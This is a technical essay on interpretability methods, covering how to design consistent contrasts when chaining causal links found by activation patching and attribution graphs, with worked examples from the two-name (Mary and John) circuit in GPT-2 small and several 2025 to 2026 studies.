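Mueller made this feature's activation the target and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the replacement value of zero. The main text of his paper describes the original target as the logit difference between two possible next tokens, but the appendix describes it as the negative log-probability of the correct token. Besides the sequence of number detectors, the new circuit contains features that respond first to all commas, then to commas within lists of numbers, and then to comma-separated lists as a whole.

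There is more reason to attach this circuit to the original one than in many cases, because the two circuits meet at a single feature, whose activation is one number, and share prompts and a replacement method. But their middle contrasts can still differ. The original circuit compares the feature's clean activation with zero, while setting a number detector to zero may lower that activation only slightly. The appendix's version of the target also has no single foil, so the joined chain might explain "4" as opposed to everything else, not "4" as opposed to one other token.

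The original search may have left out the upstream features because the chain breaks. A number detector may strengthen the layer-3 feature while weakening the prediction by another route, or the copying mechanism may make up for the detector's loss. Alternatively, the effect may reach the output but be small. Mueller kept features whose effect on the target was above 0.4. Suppose a number detector raises the layer-3 feature's activation by 0.5, and each unit of that activation raises the log-probability of "4" by 0.1. The detector passes the threshold when the target is the layer-3 feature, but its effect on the output through that feature is only 0.05, which would fail the same threshold even though the chain holds.

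The succession case therefore isn't yet an example of non-transitive dependence. One could tell which explanation is right by comparing the result of a value-matched second link with the number detector's total effect on "4".

### Why Mueller expects chains to fail

Mueller's general argument rests partly on the number of routes through a network. If each layer has $n$ neurons, a neuron has $n$ routes to any neuron two layers later and $n^2$ routes to any neuron three layers later. One of Halpern's conditions requires a particular neuron to lie on all of these routes, which is therefore unlikely. The argument shows that we can't assume a chain holds, but not how often chains fail, since the other routes may contribute little.

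These puzzles concern all-or-nothing causes, but Mueller argues that the same problem can arise with the graded effects in a neural network. A can have a strong effect on B, and B on the output, while A has hardly any effect on the output. Circuit methods also make continuous effects all-or-nothing by keeping only those above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, A's normalised effect on B is 0.3, and B's effect on the output is 0.3. Both links appear in the diagram, but if the effects multiply, A's effect on the output through B is only 0.09, which is below the threshold.

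### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs build the whole circuit from local links. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The researchers train features to replace the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later layers.

For a single prompt, they then build a local replacement model in which the features replace the MLPs. The attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalisation stay fixed at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. An error term supplies whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

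With these parts fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The input to a feature $t$ is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{constant}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node and $w_{s \to t}$ is its total weight on $t$ along all the fixed connections. Each term is an edge. An edge compares the earlier feature's actual activation with zero, because there is no counterfactual prompt. It measures the effect on the later feature's input, not on the model's output. Only the edges into the final nodes measure an effect on the output, which is scored as a token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

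The contributions along the edges into a feature add up to its input, but multiplying the edges along a path doesn't always give the path's effect. Suppose a feature receives contributions of 5, −2 and 1, so its input and activation are both 4. Removing the contribution of 5 would make the input −1. A feature can't have a negative activation, so its activation would fall to 0, a drop of 4 rather than 5. Multiplying along the path would overstate the effect on the next feature by a quarter. For small changes that keep all the features active, multiplying does give the effect along a path in the replacement model.

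The fixed attention weights are a more serious limit. In the two-name circuit, the steering heads change where the name movers attend. An attribution graph holds that attention fixed, so it can show the name movers carrying "Mary" to the last token but not why they attended to "Mary". Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to show which pairs of features make a head attend to a given position.

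To make the graphs readable, Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes that have little influence on the output over all paths combined. They calculate this influence from the absolute sizes of the edges, so positive and negative paths don't cancel. A feature can therefore stay in the graph even if its total effect is zero, like the boulder's total effect on the hiker's survival. They also check their graphs by changing features in the original model and measuring the effects on later features and the output. This is the appropriate test for a chain because attention and everything else that the graph holds fixed can respond to the change.

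### Local claims or effects on the output

Mueller recommends reading each edge in a circuit as a local claim by default. If the diagram connects A to B and B to C, a reader should remain undecided about whether A affects C, unless B is a bottleneck or meets similar conditions. He makes an exception for circuits in which every edge represents influence on the output. For path patching, he advises treating all the components on the tested path as a single unit, since effects chain along that path but may not chain from one tested path to another.

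The default reading is right for attribution graphs and for circuits that explain an internal feature, but it understates what some other methods establish. An edge from A to B found by path patching is a result about A, B and the output together, and ACDC's edges have a similar meaning within the pruned graph. Longer paths still need caution, because the next edge usually starts from a different change in B. Mueller's exception for output-scored edges should therefore cover each edge but not every path through them.

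The alternative is to require every component in a circuit to affect the output. Mueller accepts that this may be enough for editing or pruning a model. It also keeps the circuit small. A diagram of every local influence would soon become unreadable, and much of it might reflect peculiarities of the prompts. His succession circuit contains features for numbered citations, probably because many of the prompts included them. He suggests using more varied prompts so that such features have less influence on the average.

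Requiring each component to affect the output doesn't establish that the components form a chain. A may affect B and also affect the output by a route that bypasses B, while the change it makes in B has no effect on the output. A still meets the requirement, so the diagram shows a path through B that has no effect on the output. It is better to treat an effect on the output as a reason to include a component, and to test separately whether the effect follows the path.

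A strict requirement can also exclude components that the model normally uses. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

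## Designing and testing a consistent set of contrasts

Contrast mismatch is easiest to avoid before the experiments begin. A researcher can write down the claim about the whole chain first and derive both links from it:

1. State the end-to-end claim. Name the first site, the clean prompt, the counterfactual prompt, the direction of the patch and the two output tokens.
2. Derive the links. Link 1 changes the first site as the claim says and records the middle site's new value. Link 2 moves the middle site from its clean value to that recorded value, on the same clean prompt, and compares the same two output tokens.
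3. Check the prompts. Run each one without patches and confirm that the model gives the expected answer. The counterfactual prompt in the end-to-end claim should make the model favour the foil.
4. Run link 1. Patch the first site, let the rest of the network respond, and save the middle site's value for each prompt.
5. Run link 2. Insert the saved value into a new clean run and record the logits.
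6. Run the end-to-end test. Patch the first site and record the logits.
7. If steps 5 and 6 give different effects, find out how much comes from a bypass and how much from an interaction.
8. Report the contrast for every link, the direction of the patches, and the prompts that passed the check.

Steps 4 and 6 use the same run, so the researcher only has to save the logits along with the middle value. A chain with two sites takes four runs per prompt pair: the clean run, the counterfactual run, and one run for each patched site. Using the counterfactual run for both replacement values also takes four, so value matching requires no extra runs for a single chain. Each further site in the chain adds one run.

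### Four prompts for the Mary and John task

Suppose the claim is that the early heads in the two-name circuit act through the steering heads at the last token to make the model favour "Mary" over "John". The early heads are the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John".

Four prompts cover every combination of which name comes first and which name appears twice. Three are the clean prompt, the role swap and the order swap. The fourth, which we can call the double swap, makes both changes: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

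| Prompt | First name | Repeated name | Expected answer | Place of the repeated name in the first clause | Mary − John with these steering signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Mary | John | Mary | Second | 3.55 |
| Order swap | John | John | Mary | First | −0.99 |
| Double swap | John | Mary | John | Second | 1.77 |
| Role swap | Mary | Mary | John | First | −3.16 |

The last column repeats Wang and colleagues' measurements for the steering heads' name and position signals. Each value is the logit difference in a clean run with those signals inserted, not the result of running that row's prompt.

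The order swap should produce "Mary" in a normal run. It is still a useful source of values, because inserting its reversed position signal into the clean run makes the model favour "John". The role swap has to produce "John", since it is the counterfactual prompt for the whole claim.

### Which links may be joined

Earlier experiments on this circuit indicate that the early heads supply the position signal but very little of the name signal. Patching in their activations from the role-swap prompt should therefore reverse the position signal in the steering heads and leave the name signal almost unchanged. The steering heads' output on the order-swap prompt has the same combination of signals.

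The next table is for the case where the early heads supply only the position signal. Each row gives the prompt that supplies the early heads' values in link 1, and each column gives the value that link 2 inserts into the steering heads.

| Link 1 | Role-swap value | Order-swap value | Double-swap value | Value saved in link 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Order swap | No | Yes | No | Yes |
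| Double swap | No | No | No | Yes, but no effect expected |

A link that uses the role swap can be chained with one that uses the order swap, but not with another that uses the role swap. With the order-swap value, link 2 lowers the logit difference by 4.54, from 3.55 to −0.99. With the role-swap value, the drop is 6.71, which overstates the early heads' effect by 48% because it includes a change in the name signal that these heads didn't cause.

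If the early heads supplied both signals, two role-swap links would join, and a role-swap link would no longer join an order-swap link. Only the last column is right in both cases, so a researcher who doesn't yet know what the early heads supply should use the saved value. Comparing that value with the steering heads' outputs on the four prompts would then help show which signals had changed.

### Explaining a difference from the end-to-end test

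The indirect effect in step 5 may differ from the total effect in step 6. One more run helps to explain why: patch the first site while holding the middle site at its clean value. The total effect then has three parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{indirect} + \text{direct} + \text{interaction}$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a decomposition of this form for the effect of changing the input, and the same arithmetic works for a patched site. The following figures are invented.

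| Early heads | Steering heads | Mary − John | Change | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 4.0 | | |
| Clean | Saved value | 1.0 | −3.0 | Indirect |
| Patched | Clean | 3.8 | −0.2 | Direct |
| Patched | Saved value | 0.5 | −3.5 | Total |

The interaction is −3.5 + 3.0 + 0.2 = −0.3. The bypass lowers the logit difference by 0.2 on its own, and by another 0.3 when the steering heads have also changed. The chain accounts for 3.0 of the total fall of 3.5, so the claim is nearly right.

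If the total effect were large but the indirect effect zero, the early heads would matter, but not through the proposed chain. A large indirect effect with zero total effect would be another boulder case, in which other effects cancel the indirect one. Percentages are confusing when the component effects have opposite signs, so the report should give the raw changes.

An interaction can be large enough to reverse the sign of an effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the heads outside the two-name circuit with values from three-name prompts. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when they had also patched the circuit. A researcher who assumed that the first result still held after the circuit was patched would get the sign of the effect wrong.

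### Repairing links from different studies

Links reported in different papers have rarely been tested with the same contrast. For example, patching A using the order swap might change B in one paper, while patching B using a third name changes the output in another.

The best remedy is to rerun link 2, because link 1 determines which value link 2 should insert. If B's activations were saved in the first paper's experiment, this takes one new run per prompt. Otherwise, the researcher has to repeat link 1 as well. Rerunning only link 1 with the third-name prompt would make the prompts match, but not necessarily the middle values.

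If the middle values already match and only the foils differ, a researcher may not need to rerun anything. Logit differences add, so a researcher who saved the logits from link 2 can use them to compute that link's effect for the foil in the claim.

A tested formula for the middle site can also give an estimate. In the formula fitted to the steering heads, position accounts for 4.62 of the role swap's effect, which is close to the 4.54 that Wang and colleagues measured when they reversed the position signal alone. But few sites have such a formula, and this one applies only to these heads and this kind of prompt.

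When none of this is possible, the two results should remain separate claims: "patching A from the order swap changes B" and "patching B from the third-name prompt changes the preference for Mary over John". Both may be useful, and the first suggests which value of B to test next.

### Fixed counterfactuals and filtered prompts

A benchmark can fix the input side of the contrast for everyone who uses it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks, models and prompt pairs. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

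Each Mary and John prompt in the benchmark has eight counterfactuals. The variable track uses three that correspond to the order swap, the role swap and the double swap. The circuit track uses one that replaces the repeated name with a third name. Results from the two tracks therefore can't automatically be chained, even when the model and clean prompt are the same.

The benchmark also provides some evidence for using the same contrast to find circuits and to test them. One of its measures averages the gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is a perfect score. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 when it used counterfactual values to find the circuits and 0.29 when it used mean values. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues had expected counterfactual values to do better, because the benchmark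 also uses them to test the circuits. The result doesn't show that mean values would do worse in a test that also used means.

Some methods score an entire path at once, which avoids joining edges with different contrasts but doesn't guarantee a good circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes one that replaces the signal along a single path from the input to the output with its counterfactual value. On the two-name task, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where random circuits scored 0.72.

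Fixed pairs are useful only if the model gives the expected answers. In the variable track, Mueller and colleagues drop every example that the model gets wrong on either the original prompt or any of the counterfactuals. This filter can remove a lot of data. GPT-2 small answered 92% of the benchmark's two-name prompts correctly, and Llama-3.1 8B answered 71% correctly. If errors were independent and equally common on all four prompts, GPT-2 small would get all four right in about 72% of sets, and Llama in only 25%. Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, so the filter would keep more sets than these estimates suggest.

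In *Failure by Interference*, a study of how models close brackets in code, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) used a weaker check. The prompt "print(str(819", for example, needs two closing brackets, which the models they tested represent as one token. They kept clean prompts that the model completed correctly and made counterfactuals by adding an opening bracket. They kept a counterfactual only if the model gave its correct token a higher logit than the clean prompt's correct token. The counterfactual's correct token didn't have to be the model's top prediction.

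This weaker check is enough for a claim about one token rather than another. However, when no counterfactual passed for a given model and number of brackets, Rai and colleagues relaxed the filter so they could still run the comparison. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a chain built on such prompts would have a foil that the model didn't favour on the counterfactual prompt.

Both links also need the same filtered set of prompts. If a researcher filters separately for each link, the two averages may cover different prompts.

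### Donor prompts as controls

A donor is a prompt that supplies the replacement activations. Changing the donor while keeping the patched sites the same helps show what information the patch transfers.

Wessel used two kinds of donor in the study of ABA and ABB patterns. A matched donor shares the target prompt's rule and words, while a shuffled donor shares only the rule. When the target prompt contained no examples, patching the induction heads in Llama 3.1-8B gave 39% accuracy on ABA with matched donors and 36% with shuffled ones. For Gemma 2-2B, shuffled donors produced 73% of the effect of matched donors, close to the share when the prompt contained one example.

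Such ratios mean little when the effect is small. Patching Qwen 3-4B with matched donors raised its ABA accuracy to only 7 percentage points above zero, so Wessel reported the comparison for ABB instead.

Wessel also checked that the choice of heads and the content of the patch mattered. Patching random heads outside the circuit left ABA accuracy below 1%. Replacing the rule vector with random vectors of the same length gave an accuracy of 0.5%.

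The Mary and John chain could use similar controls:

- A shuffled donor has different names but reverses the position signal, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". If the early heads supply only the position, it should work about as well as the role swap.
- A null donor keeps the names and their order but changes an irrelevant word, such as "store" to "park". Patching from it should have almost no effect.
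- Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads shows how much of the effect depends on the selected heads.

These controls belong in both links. If the shuffled donor works in link 1 but the value it produces has no effect in link 2, the chain may depend on the particular names.

### One causal model for every link

In causal abstraction, researchers write a small causal model of how they think the network does a task, and match each variable in it to part of the network's activations. They then make the same replacement, called an interchange intervention, in the causal model and the network, and check whether the outputs agree.

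One benchmark task is adding two-digit numbers, and its causal model has a variable for carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the causal model on 17 + 25 but take the carry from 30 + 47, it returns 32 instead of 42. The researcher makes the corresponding replacement in the network and checks whether it also answers 32. The score is the proportion of pairs on which the network and the causal model agree. For this variable, the best score in Llama was 65%, and Gemma's results were at chance, so these models may not have a carry variable in the form that the methods tested for.

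A causal model helps with chaining because it gives the expected result of every replacement in advance. For multiple-choice questions, the benchmark's model finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the clean prompt has options A to D and the fourth is correct, while in the counterfactual prompt the second is correct and has the letter Q. Replacing the position with its counterfactual value should make the network answer B, the second letter in the clean prompt, while replacing the letter should make it answer Q. The two interventions therefore have different foils even though they use the same pair of prompts.

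The method that learns which directions in the activations match each variable scored 91% for the place and 100% for the letter in Llama's best layers. These results don't establish the chain from place to letter. Mueller and colleagues note that their score measures whether one variable matches the network, not whether the whole causal model does.

A small invented network shows how large this gap can be. The causal model copies an input $t$ to $x$, $x$ to $m$, and $m$ to the output $Y$. The network instead copies $t$ separately to $x$ and $m$, and $Y$ is 1 if an odd number of $t$, $x$ and $m$ are 1.

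| Experiment | $t$ | $x$ | $m$ | $Y$ in the network | $Y$ in the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace $x$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace $m$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs also agree when $t$ is 1, so both variables score 100%. But in the network, $x$ has no effect on $m$ and affects the output only through a bypass. Value matching would reveal this, because the saved value of $m$ would equal its clean value. The network is contrived, but scores for single variables can't rule it out.

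A variable may also match the network in more than one way. Makou and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate explanation for some toy models and found that several met the usual criteria, including different ways of matching the same causal model to a network. Two studies could therefore both report a link involving "position" but refer to different directions in the activations. To join the links, a researcher has to use the same part of the network in both, not just the same variable name.

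### States the network may never reach

A patched run mixes activations from different prompts, which can put the network in a state that no prompt would produce. When the steering heads carry the reversed position signal in the clean run, they direct the name movers away from "Mary" even though the sentence repeats "John". Later layers might respond to this combination in ways they never do in normal use.

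Recent evidence suggests that unnatural states are common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for a simple setting that replacing individual coordinates will produce values outside the natural set if one tries enough combinations. For example, if all natural values lie on a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is off the circle. The paper also found that three techniques researchers use in practice produced unnatural activations.

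An unnatural state can still give a correct result, since whatever is unusual about it may not affect the later layers. The result is misleading when the patch works through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts a dispute about such cases. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a vector can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens.

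Harmful cases are difficult to distinguish from harmless ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' responses, measures how far a patched activation is from the average natural activation, allowing for how much natural activations normally vary. It flags distances above 2 and classifies a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score.

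Both thresholds are questionable. If natural activations follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, their typical distance on this measure is about $\sqrt{d}$. For a vector of 64 numbers that is 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every natural activation unless the software rescales the distance. Setting the threshold from held-out natural activations would be safer. The size of the effect is also a poor guide, because a patch that works through the normal route can have a large effect.

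*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that distance measures of this kind assess only the patched site. The paper modifies a model by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the harmful interventions are known and methods for detecting them can be scored.

Other studies have found little sign of a problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3, compared patched activations with clean ones and with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The patched and clean vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and their lengths differed by no more than 10%. The similarity between natural activations was mostly above 0.997, so a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that a patch is harmless. Patches at the next token position provide stronger evidence, because they moved the activations by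 a similar amount but had a very different effect on the confidence the model expressed. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Value matching doesn't remove the problem, because the saved value comes from a run that already contains a patch. But the researcher can use the four prompts to check that value. If the early heads supply only the position, the steering heads' saved output should resemble their natural output on the order-swap prompt. The researcher can also check whether the name movers shift their attention from the first place to the second, as they should on a natural order-swap prompt. If both checks succeed and the null donor has no effect, a dormant pathway is less likely but still possible.

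### Consistent contrasts and varied data

A single set of contrasts may also give a narrow explanation. Mueller recommends using diverse data to find causes, then testing on held-out data that differs from it in controlled ways. He also recommends both ablating a component when it is active and activating it when it is normally inactive. Otherwise, researchers may consistently miss the kinds of information that a model stores in several places.

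The two-name circuit is an example of this risk. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ranking heads by noising with only name swaps would have left all four induction heads outside the top 26. With three-name prompts, one of these heads ranks second.

A researcher can vary the data and keep the contrasts consistent by fixing the contrasts within each chain and varying them between repetitions of the chain. Some repetitions can change the names, places and sentence templates while making the same kind of comparison, and the researcher can average their results if they are similar. Repetitions that use another kind of counterfactual, such as a third name, support different claims, so the researcher needs to average their results separately.

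The two-by-two set already provides 12 ordered pairs, because each of its four prompts can be the clean prompt with any of the other three as its counterfactual. Each of the three swaps has four pairs, and the score is always the clean prompt's answer minus the other name. Exchanging the prompts in a pair turns noising into denoising, so the set covers both directions.

If a chain holds in one repetition and fails in another, the researcher should test the same sites with the same saved-value procedure on both sets of prompts before concluding that the model uses different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found copying circuits that looked different but worked on each other's inputs. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They confirmed in six models that the two rules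 relied on different components, and the circuits they found for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

The number of runs depends mainly on how many chains the researcher tests. For one chain, the 12 pairs in each set of four prompts need four unpatched runs and 24 patched ones. Measuring the direct effects as well adds 12, for a total of 40 runs per set, so 1,000 sets would take 40,000 runs.

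Searching for chains takes far more runs. Patching every head in GPT-2 small once takes 146 runs per prompt pair, including the two unpatched runs. Each of the 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other also needs its own saved value, which brings the total to 9,650 runs. Choosing candidates by ordinary patching and using value matching only for those takes fewer runs. With nine early heads and four steering heads, it takes 2 + 9 + 36 = 47 runs per prompt pair. The candidates should include heads found by both noising and denoising, since any head missed in the first search won't be tested with value matching.
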